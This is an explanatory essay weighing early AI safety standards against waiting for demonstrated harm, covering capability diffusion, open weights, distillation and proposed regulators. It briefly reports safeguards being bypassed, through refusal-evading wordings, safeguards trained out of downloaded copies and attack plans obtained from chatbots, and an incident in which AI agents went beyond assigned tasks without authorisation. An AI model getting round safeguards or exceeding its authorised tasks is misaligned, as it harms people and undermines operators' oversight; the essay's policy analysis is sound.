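# Setting AI safety standards before frontier capabilities spread: the case for acting early and the cases for waiting

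## What the window is and why it might close

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Examples in late 2026 are Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Only a handful of companies can build anything comparable, but other developers later learn to match a given capability at lower cost, and some of them publish their models for anyone to download. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developers to many other developers and users.

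Most AI capabilities that spread are welcome, but a few could do great damage in the wrong hands, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or coaching an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The window is the time between when people foresee such a capability, or a few organisations first build it, and when almost anyone can get it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told policymakers that their chance to establish lasting safeguards was closing, and urged Congress to pass binding safety requirements before it adjourned. OpenAI is one of the few companies that such requirements would cover. Others think the window is the wrong time to write rules, or that it should be used for something else.

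### Why so few organisations can build one

A developer trains a model by running a very large body of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strengths of the connections between them until the outputs improve. These strengths are called weights, or parameters. Training requires huge numbers of specialised chips, whose processing power is called "compute". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of the data, skilled labour and compute for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks these inputs, finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion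 between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Developers who follow the leaders face a lower barrier, because better chips and more efficient training methods reduce the cost of reaching any given level of capability, even as the cost of reaching the frontier rises. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest does other work, such as selecting posts for social media feeds, and chips scattered among many owners do not make a training cluster. Still, that leaves a good deal of capacity that others might use to repeat what the leaders did earlier. Running a trained model costs even less. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues,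 2023) points out that many more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to create one.

Few people know how to run a training effort on this scale, and chips are no use without them. Epoch AI recounts that when Meta set out to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and delivered soup to them in person. But expertise spreads easily, both through researchers who change employers and through published papers. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that many of the most capable models relied on simple algorithms and freely available data, so the technical barriers to reproducing them were often low.

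Trade secrets matter too, especially the knowledge of which ideas work at scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives an idea of what that knowledge costs. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, but only about a tenth of it went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took roughly 23 and 12 per cent. A competitor can skip much of the exploration by learning what worked from a publication, a rumour, close study of a rival's model or simply the news that something is possible. If that is right, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits that prediction, Z.ai does not clearly fit it, and Denain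 and Wu call the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a more direct route. It passes on much of the stronger model's ability at lower cost. Anderljung and colleagues describe how, in March 2023, Stanford researchers retrained Meta's LLaMA model on sample answers from an OpenAI model and produced an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. The practice has since grown. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Denain and Wu cite this figure as a sign of how followers catch up.

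Meta had offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week people had posted them on several public websites. Weights are a computer file, and whoever obtains the file gets the product of all the compute, skill and secret knowledge that went into the model.

### From a few hands to many

Capabilities can often spread without theft, because developers deliberately publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They have good reasons to do so. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which would keep the most dangerous systems closed, still says that open weights let people use models privately on their own machines, adapt them to neglected languages, reproduce research, audit models independently and depend less on a few suppliers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update,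 put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, cut off a customer, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy that someone else has downloaded, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible. People with the right skills can often train the safeguards out of a downloaded copy. The copy may also become more capable after release, as users find better ways to prompt it, connect it to other software or retrain it on specialised data. The window for a dangerous capability could therefore close without anyone releasing a new model.

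Mass distributed harm is large-scale harm that many separate people or groups could each cause, so that stopping most of them is not enough. In a hypothetical case, a hundred thousand strangers each hold a model that could guide an attack on a city's water supply, and nobody has a list of them. If a thousand want to try it and the police stop 99 per cent, ten attacks still go ahead. A recall of cars with faulty brakes is different. The manufacturer can trace most of the owners, and each repair makes the roads a little safer, so a recall that reaches nine cars in ten fixes most of the problem.

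It is uncertain how many people would try to make a biological or chemical weapon, and how much a model would help them. They would need materials and equipment as well as instructions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to tell how much those physical obstacles still hold people back.

### A moving frontier and fixed dangers

A safety standard is a voluntary or legally required practice for developing, testing, securing or releasing models. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a minimum set under which developers would test for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine the model, decide how to release it based on the risk found, and keep watching for new information after release. Companies already do some of this voluntarily. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, leading firms signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul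 in 2024. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

A standard needs a test for when it applies. One common test is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability that triggers stronger safeguards. In 2025 several developers added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Another is a threshold of training compute, which is easier for regulators to check and spares small developers. Toner and Fist, writing for CSET in 2023, thought compute thresholds were useful but easy to game. They compared the thresholds to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large payments into small ones.

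The same two writers noticed that "frontier" had come to mean both models at the cutting edge, wherever that happens to be, and any model above a certain level of danger. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) later applied this distinction to policy, separating frontier targets, which concern whatever models are most advanced at the time, from fixed-capability targets, which concern one level of ability wherever it appears. A government that wants to know how fast the field is moving has a frontier target and can watch only the few projects with the largest computing clusters. Stopping novices from engineering smallpox in a garage is a fixed-capability target, which gets harder to meet every year because that level of ability keeps getting cheaper after someone first reaches it.

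Most misuse is of this fixed kind because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the job, not the best one. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually, they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, export controls on chips may limit how many organisations can assemble hundreds of thousands of advanced processors, but they cannot stop a person from using eight of them in a basement.

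One objection is that the frontier may still be what matters if defenders always have better models than attackers, because the newest model can guard against everything weaker. Toner accepts that this may work in some cases, but treats it as one part of a broader effort to prepare for what is coming. A policy aimed at the frontier also better suits some dangers, such as people losing control of a highly capable AI system, because that risk arises first with the most advanced models.

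A standard that covers only the most advanced models stops covering a dangerous model as soon as the frontier moves on, even though that model is still just as dangerous. Covering every model above a fixed level of danger avoids this, but the standard must then apply to more and more developers, and eventually to hobbyists.

### The dilemma of control

The difficulty of knowing when to act is older than AI. Its best-known account is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells the book's main example, the motor car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but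 nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today everyone knows about these problems, but change is hard because so much else depends on the car.

Collingridge thought better forecasting would not help. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), add that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open and, where the cost of a remedy is unknown, to favour those with low fixed costs. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and people who cannot foresee a harm cannot judge how much flexibility to buy. For example, nobody in 1908 could have set a sensible budget for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy tries to resolve this by arguing that most technologies fall somewhere between the extremes of knowing nothing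 and knowing too late.

The historical record supports Croy on this. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points to nuclear power and civil aviation, where regulators kept the danger in check even though engineers could not fully work out the chances of disaster in advance. They succeeded largely because the hazard was confined to a limited number of facilities with competent operators, and because few people opposed strict control. The article places artificial intelligence in a much less promising group, along with other broad and loosely defined capabilities whose risks depend on how people choose to use them. Frontier AI during the window resembles nuclear power in that a few large organisations do the work, but there is no similar agreement about the need for control. Once a capability has spread, it is no longer confined to a small number of sites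 either.

Diffusion makes one side of Collingridge's dilemma worse and may ease the other. Changing the motor car late is expensive, but withdrawing a model that other people have already copied is close to impossible. However, the first developers of a dangerous capability can measure it before most people have it, which gives some advance notice that no one had in 1908. That notice is partial, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes robust evidence for some risks, including cybersecurity, while evidence for others still rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may do something useless or harmful, and those who wait for proof may leave people exposed.

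People respond to this dilemma in four ways. Advocates of early standards would impose binding rules on the leading developers now, while there are few of them and before dangerous capabilities reach people whom rules can't restrain. Others would wait until serious harm has been demonstrated, because they expect rules written before the risks are understood to address the wrong problems and then remain in force. A third group worries mainly that premature warnings and rules will fail publicly and discredit later ones. Advocates of societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, would use the window to prepare, for example by patching software and stockpiling protective equipment.

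Much of the disagreement is about facts. How long do capabilities take to spread, and so how much time is there to set standards? Is a bad rule harder to undo if it is adopted early? Would rules on a handful of firms bind the developers who come after them, some of them abroad? Do disasters and near misses lead governments to regulate well, or only hastily? The nearest thing to a test so far is the case of cyberattack capabilities, which made these questions pressing for governments and companies in 2026.

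## The case for setting standards early

The argument for acting during the window has five premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first at a few firms.
2. Those capabilities will spread.
3. After they spread, some of the people who hold them will cause severe harm.
4. Standards are cheaper to set and enforce while the firms are few.
5. Standards set then will still reduce harm later.

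A person could believe that AI will help terrorists and still reject early standards, because rules for today's leading companies might do nothing about the copies others make in three years.

### A few firms get there first

Many AI rules that governments had adopted or proposed by 2023 applied to particular uses, such as policing or running a power grid. Anderljung and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought such rules would miss some of the worst risks from frontier models. They gave three reasons.

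One argument for setting standards early is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but individual skills sometimes arrive abruptly. Researchers have seen language models suddenly become able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi, although others dispute how real these jumps are. Developers cannot test for every possible skill, and users find more after release. People discovered, for example, that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems.

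Another problem was that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is on sale. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. Harmful requests are also often hard to tell from harmless ones, since writing a propaganda leaflet takes the same skill as writing a company newsletter. The last problem was proliferation, since other people may download, steal or reproduce the model.

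These problems make each other worse. If a developer misses a dangerous ability in testing and publishes the model, everyone else can use that ability before anyone knows it needs safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted oversight to start during development. They proposed a process for writing and updating standards, a requirement that developers register and report what they are building, and an authority that could punish violations or perhaps license models.

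All this assumes that the dangerous models will come from a small number of known developers. The high cost of training makes that likely for frontier models, but the assumption is weaker for models that are not general-purpose. In one experiment that Anderljung and colleagues cite, researchers used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It listed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. Such a system costs far less than a frontier model, and Anderljung and colleagues exclude it from their definition of frontier AI because they think more targeted laws should deal with it. Unexpected capabilities also weaken the assumption, because a user may be the first to discover, through prompting, an ability that the developer never found.

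### Why they would spread

Lehane wrote in OpenAI's September 2026 statement that risky capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories". Anderljung and colleagues had earlier collected examples of how quickly AI capabilities spread. Anyone could use StyleGAN, which generates photographs of people who do not exist, as soon as NVIDIA released it, and fake social media accounts with its faces appeared the same year. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and an outside group published a similarly capable system two years later. About seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, DeepMind had a stronger one, Gopher, though it did not announce Gopher for another year.

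The paper warns that these cases may not be typical, and they support different conclusions about how capabilities spread. Gopher came from another very well-funded laboratory, so GPT-3's abilities had reached a second developer but not the public. StyleGAN reached the public because NVIDIA chose to publish it. The StyleGAN example favors the case for early standards, because a rule can influence a company's decision to publish much more easily than a rival's independent discovery. So far, such a rule would have little to build on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI that covers the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly.

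### Who would do the harm

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) states the third premise in its simplest form. It argues that with AI assistants, "orders of magnitude more people could have the required skills" for bioterrorism, so the risk grows by orders of magnitude too. The conclusion about risk does not follow, because most of the people who gain the skills will have neither the materials nor the wish to kill. Disease is still the most worrying case, because it spreads by itself and a single attacker could be enough.

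A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work out how it happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, does this for a terrorist attack. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues studied how mistakes by developers, model distributors and governments could each contribute at different stages of a model's life. Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the group counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these figures from definitions of a critical incident or risk in certain frontier AI laws.

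The paper ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. In the interview, Casper said people can already foresee the likely routes to great harm: biological, chemical and digital, all of which companies and government institutes already test for. He said they can also foresee that attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

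The expectation about models rules out only an attack that uses a well-guarded closed model. It is still useful to advocates of early standards, because both remaining routes start with a developer's decision, made before any attacker turns up, about how well to guard a model or whether to publish its weights. A standard can address either decision if the developer is within the law's reach. Casper also hopes that, if an attack does happen, the work will speed up an informed discussion so that no second or third attack follows.

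Terrorists are interested in AI. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, also cites a test by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor. The office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for attacks, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electricity grid. Large companies run all four services, so a safeguards standard could apply to them directly, without waiting for capabilities to spread.

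However, people bombed cities before chatbots existed, and we cannot tell from a viable plan how much the model added to what a determined person could have found elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. There is good evidence that violent groups will use whatever AI they can get, but much less that AI will let them kill on a new scale, and the case for early standards relies heavily on that second claim.

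### Cheaper while the firms are few

Anthropic, in *The case for targeted regulation* (2024), called the general-purpose model "the easiest thing to track and regulate", and events in the summer of 2026 supported this. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), Anthropic briefly withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June after a Commerce Department order restricted foreign access to them. OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. Officials had to deal with only two companies, rather than with thousands of people holding downloaded copies.

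There is also a political reason to set standards early. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes the regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers and an interest group that is still forming. Policymakers do not know at first what harm the technology will do, and they can mostly find out only by watching people use it, so how fast they learn depends on how fast the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry political power, which comes down to the votes it can deliver. Those votes depend on how many people work in the industry and its supply chain, how much the public likes it, how much money it can give to campaigns, and whether its supporters live where their votes matter most, such as places with close elections. By the time policymakers know which rule they want, the industry may be able to block it.

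Callander uses no equations and does not estimate how fast either side is moving, so the argument shows only that policymakers could lose the race. The main cautionary example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

Nobody yet knows what detailed AI rules should contain, so the case for acting early does not mean Congress should write them now. Callander suggests deciding early who will have authority over AI, perhaps by creating a new agency, and asks readers to imagine the finance industry if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s. Congress could also keep the sources of political power apart, for instance by separating the businesses with the most money from those with many employees and a popular message.

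That second remedy is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. Standards are easy to enforce when there are few firms, but Callander would like the industry to be divided and competitive so that it lacks the unified strength to overwhelm the political system. The chapter also warns that companies that enter a market first can lobby for early standards that favour their own technology, and that later entrants may then imitate it instead of trying something better.

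### Looking back at the first deadline

On 31 October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months and wrote that the window for preventing risks was "closing fast". As evidence, it cited the speed of AI progress. Scores on SWE-bench, a test made of real programming problems, had risen from 2 to 49 per cent in a year. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of science questions on which human experts score about 81 per cent, scores had risen from 39 to 77 per cent in ten months.

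The company asked that developers publish their safety plans and test results, that governments give them reasons to make those plans good, and that the rules be simple enough to avoid pointless burdens. It warned that delay could end in "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) describes how that might happen. A major AI-enabled attack would alarm a public that already dislikes AI, and the government might respond with export controls, compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models.

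When the eighteen months ended at the end of April 2026, a few states had passed disclosure laws, but Congress had not adopted binding national safety requirements. No AI catastrophe had occurred. Anthropic's warning was accurate about hacking, where its own Claude Mythos Preview changed minds in Washington that spring. It was less accurate about biology. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow".

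The window was less convincing as a deadline. Amodei wrote in June of a "unique window of opportunity", and three months later Lehane described a window that was closing again. People who have seen one deadline pass quietly have some reason to doubt the next. Advocates can answer that the window never had a single closing date and that every month of delay lets more capability spread without safeguards. That is plausible, but it only supports acting quickly in general and doesn't justify choosing eighteen months over thirty.

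Amodei also conceded much to people who had preferred to wait, arguing that laws written in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of creating useless compliance work while missing the most important dangers. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary policy. If a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, Amodei wrote, the ones that turn out to matter little may well take up 95 per cent of the effort. Laws are also much harder to amend than company policies. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure rules first, expecting them to supply the evidence for stricter ones later. This is a modest form of early action, close to what Callander recommends, because it sets up some means of regulating AI before anyone has to decide exactly how to use them.

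OpenAI was slower to support early standards. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, accused it of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, California's disclosure law, while legislators were still debating it. By September 2026 Lehane was listing SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, and endorsed four more California bills on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, companion chatbots for children and teenagers, and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities".

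OpenAI changed its position because of what it had seen models do, without waiting for anyone to die. Advocates of early standards would like governments to act on the same kind of evidence. A sceptic could take the change as evidence for waiting, since OpenAI made it when it had better information. Lehane argued that waiting too long had become a greater risk than taking an imperfect first step.

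### Three plans for a regulator

Standards set now may still reduce harm in five years, depending on how governments write them. Between early June and mid-July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plans and found that all three executives wanted independent tests of frontier models before release, a leading role for the United States, and rules for a small class of very capable models.

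Amodei would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release. The system would need legal protections to stop officials from using that power to reward friends or punish enemies.

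Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a body more like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and which polices them under federal supervision. Under the plan in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be offered in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis told Axios that it should ideally be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About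 to Design an AI Regulator*.

In the Financial Times, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology. SiliconANGLE pointed out that enforcement would be difficult because outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre, whereas inspectors can walk around a uranium enrichment plant.

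The plans differ most in how much they require at the outset. Amodei's regulator could stop a dangerous release from its first day, but Congress would have to pass a law first. Hassabis's proposed body could start within months because it would be voluntary at first, but a developer in a hurry could therefore ignore it. Altman's forum offers the most to other countries but also depends most on their agreement. Critics of all three plans fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Altman's article offers a partial answer, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026): "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

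None of the plans handles the spread of capabilities well. Suppose a law modeled on Amodei's plan covers models trained with more than 100 units of compute, and a certain dangerous ability takes 120 units today. If better methods halve that amount, a newcomer can reach the same ability with 60 units without being tested. Hassabis avoids this by using test scores to define a frontier model, but the standards body would keep updating the thresholds as AI improves, and everything below them would be exempt. If the threshold rises from 70 to 85 over a year, a new open-weight model that scores 75 escapes review, although it would have needed review a year earlier. Altman's forum uses access as a reward, but access is worth less once a comparable model is free to download.

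The companies have not asked for the alternative, a fixed threshold for each danger, which more and more developers would cross over time. Lehane expects open models from around the world to approach today's frontier, yet wants the safety requirements to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to become an indirect policy on open weights. This makes the fifth premise the weakest. Early standards can still gain time, for example by making weights harder to steal or by delaying a release until defenders are ready. But it is harder to see how rules that apply only to the leading developers would restrain someone who reaches the same capability later.

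AB 1864, one of the bills that Lehane endorsed, avoids this problem. It would require companies that make synthetic genes, or the benchtop machines that produce them, to follow federal screening standards. Someone who needs made-to-order DNA for a weapon has to get past the supplier whether the instructions came from a frontier model, an old open-weight one or a textbook. Suppliers remain a bottleneck after the AI has spread, and the bill places no duty on AI developers.

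## The case for waiting until harm is demonstrated

Gene-synthesis screening is unusual among safety proposals because the people writing the rules know what they want to keep out of the wrong hands. Most rules for frontier models rest on guesses about systems that nobody has built yet. People who favor waiting think such guesses lead to bad laws, and they expect lawmakers to write better ones once they can see the danger.

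The American policy analyst Dean Ball made this case in 2024 in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was arguing against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from very large AI models, which the governor later vetoed. The bill would not have applied to any model then available to the public. Ball wanted legislators to wait for clearer proof that AI models could cause a catastrophe, and added that he would not necessarily be shocked if it came soon.

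Waiting for proof that a model could cause harm is different from waiting for the harm itself. If a government laboratory finds that a model can break into a power company's computers unaided, it has demonstrated the potential for harm, although nobody has lost electricity. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) called for policy to focus on "specific, demonstrable harms rather than speculative risks", which sounds more like waiting for harm to occur. Ball's version, which requires only proof of potential, is much easier to defend, although someone still has to decide which test results are serious enough to act on.

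### Why late rules might be better rules

Ball expected evidence to improve the law, because legislators would know which risks were likely and could write for those. Proof of real danger would also bring in the federal government, which he thinks is better suited than California to regulate frontier AI. He worried that a state regulating AI on speculation could set a precedent for doing the same to other promising technologies. And AI might disappoint, as it had in earlier "winters", when breakthroughs led to much less progress than researchers had hoped. Two years of rapid progress have removed that last reason for waiting, but his other reasons do not depend on AI disappointing.

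In September 2025, Ball gave the podcast 80,000 Hours an example of what lawmakers could not yet know. Future models may learn new skills on the job. A developer might make this possible by giving the model a very large working memory, which would leave the model itself unchanged since testing. Or the model might update its own parameters during use, so that people would no longer be using the same model that passed the tests. Ball did not want the law to assume either approach.

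The history of the European Union's AI Act lends some support to this worry. According to *A Moving Target* (July 2025), by the policy writer Anton Leicht, the drafters began by regulating particular uses of AI. When general-purpose models arrived, they added late provisions based on training compute and on checks before release. Developers then began to get more of their gains by letting models think for longer when answering, and to release improvements step by step, so officials had to adjust the rules again through a code of practice. Leicht concluded that nobody yet knew enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. Still, he supported reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, and he was glad that the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

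Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that legislators usually cannot easily correct a badly aimed law, and that they are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Companies reorganise around a new statute, and compliance work creates a group of people who want to keep it. A rule made in one big market can also spread beyond it. California's flammability rule for furniture fabric became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers across the country used flame-retardant chemicals before people understood how they harmed health.

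Such cases are good evidence that bad rules last. They are weaker evidence that haste is a more common mistake than delay, because Dickinson and Frazier do not count the times governments acted too late, as with leaded petrol. The cases also do not show that anyone wrote the furniture rule in a hurry.

If legislators must act, the two law scholars would have each statute take effect only once an agency has the expertise to enforce it, and expire unless its results justify renewal. They doubt that politicians have the patience for this, so they would rely mostly on the common law, in which judges apply old principles such as negligence to new disputes and nobody has to predict what AI will be like in five years.

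Lawsuits suit cases like a chatbot that defames someone or a robot that injures a worker, but they are little help against mass killing. Ball, who shares much of Dickinson and Frazier's scepticism about statutes, mocked the idea that a terrorist's legal liability for a pandemic was any comfort: "I look forward to suing them." Lawsuits can also discourage innovation, as Dickinson and Frazier fear legislation would. The National Law Review article cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that a surge in liability risk for suppliers of polymers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants.

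### What an advocate of early rules has to believe

Supporters of SB 1047 told Ball that by the time the evidence arrived, it would be too late. He replied in his Hyperdimensional essay that this follows only if three conditions all hold: models leap from doing little harm to being capable of catastrophe (something like $500 million in damage), those models are uncontrolled, and governments stay indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

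Ball saw four ways in which a dangerous model might end up uncontrolled, and any one of them would do:

- The leading model is open from the start. Ball thought this very unlikely, because someone would have to spend billions of dollars on a catastrophically dangerous model and then give it away.
- A company keeps its model closed but guards it badly. Ball expected companies to notice, since people who try to get around a model's safeguards leave a pattern of activity that the company can detect.
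- Open developers quickly match the closed ones and publish. Ball had Meta and the French company Mistral in mind, and thought their investors, employees and public reputations would restrain them.
- A malicious group or state trains a model of its own. Ball thought the cost would defeat most groups, and a hostile state would not care about being sued by California's attorney general.

He found the sudden leap the most believable part. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's value than on the attacker's skill, so software that searches widely might find a target that is both valuable and badly defended. He found official indifference much harder to believe. The federal government had taken control of much of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and the Defense Production Act already gave it drastic powers over AI companies.

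An outcome that needs several conditions at once is often unlikely, but the four routes make this one more likely, because only one of them has to open. Suppose, with invented figures, that each route has a one-in-five chance of opening, that a sudden leap and an indifferent government are each as likely as not, and that all of these are independent. The chance that at least one route opens is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, and the chance of all three conditions together is about 15 per cent. Someone could accept Ball's whole framework and still find that risk far too high.

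Ball told 80,000 Hours that he would invest his own money based on his picture of the future, but that 60 or 70 per cent confidence in it was not enough to justify laws that affect many people. Asked whether this discarded useful information, he said that acting on such guesses would do worse on average, because he distrusts his own intuitions and thinks everyone should distrust theirs.

The framework also requires his opponents to show that harm would jump from nothing to catastrophe, but their case doesn't depend on this. Waiting fails whenever the time between convincing evidence and widespread access is shorter than the time a government needs to pass and enforce a rule, which can happen even if models improve quite gradually.

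### How the beliefs have fared

Hacking is the best test so far, because a dangerous capability has already arrived there. There was some warning. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes sophisticated abilities in models throughout 2025, a marked jump with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and then Claude Mythos Preview in April. In a June podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball said he had expected frightening cyber capabilities in late 2025 or early 2026. This record counts against the idea that dangerous capabilities appear in a sudden leap. It also weakens the complaint that acting early means relying on guesswork, because if an outside analyst could date the danger to within a few months, legislators could have prepared for it.

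Ball correctly predicted that the leading model would not be open at release. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies. His confidence in companies' safeguards for closed models looks less justified now that government auditors have obtained viable attack plans from four leading chatbots. He had also considered only misuse by outsiders, with the developer watching for it. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (August 2026), Ball wrote that an incident involving Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share models, showed that AI agents can go beyond their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways their operators neither anticipated nor authorised.

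The expectation that open developers would hold back has fared worst. Aspen Digital reports that Britain's AI Security Institute judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, to be only four to seven months behind the frontier. Ball had allowed governments 6 to 18 months to react, so that gap is near or below the bottom of his range. The restraints he relied on were those of Western companies. He had thought China's government would find a catastrophically capable model as threatening as anyone else would, but by June 2026 he said it seemed more worried about labour issues. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that he had wrongly expected the Chinese developer DeepSeek to have closed its best model by the end of March.

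None of this amounts to a catastrophe. Ball said only that responsible companies would not publish models they knew to be catastrophic, not that capable open models would not appear. Malicious groups have less reason to try training their own models when they can download someone else's.

California and New York passed disclosure laws, and in 2026 the federal government imposed export controls on frontier models with what Ball described as about 90 minutes' notice. Ball had predicted this in 2024, writing that a government that feels threatened "tends to lash out aggressively". But the controls were not the well-aimed federal law that waiting was supposed to produce, and Ball himself is among their critics. Congress had still passed no binding safety requirements when OpenAI's Chris Lehane appealed to it in September. In California, almost two years passed between the first text of SB 1047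 and the day its much milder successor, SB 53, took effect. This record suggests that a frightened government can block a product within hours but needs more than 18 months to write a considered rule.

### What changed Ball's mind, and what did not

By September 2025, Ball supported SB 53. The bill required less than SB 1047 would have, and he had come to a better understanding with its supporters, but he told 80,000 Hours that the technology had also changed his view. Within about a month of the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. After using o1 a little, Ball thought superhuman coding or mathematics was well within sight. He drew that conclusion from a capability he had seen, before anyone had been hurt, much as advocates of early standards ask governments to do.

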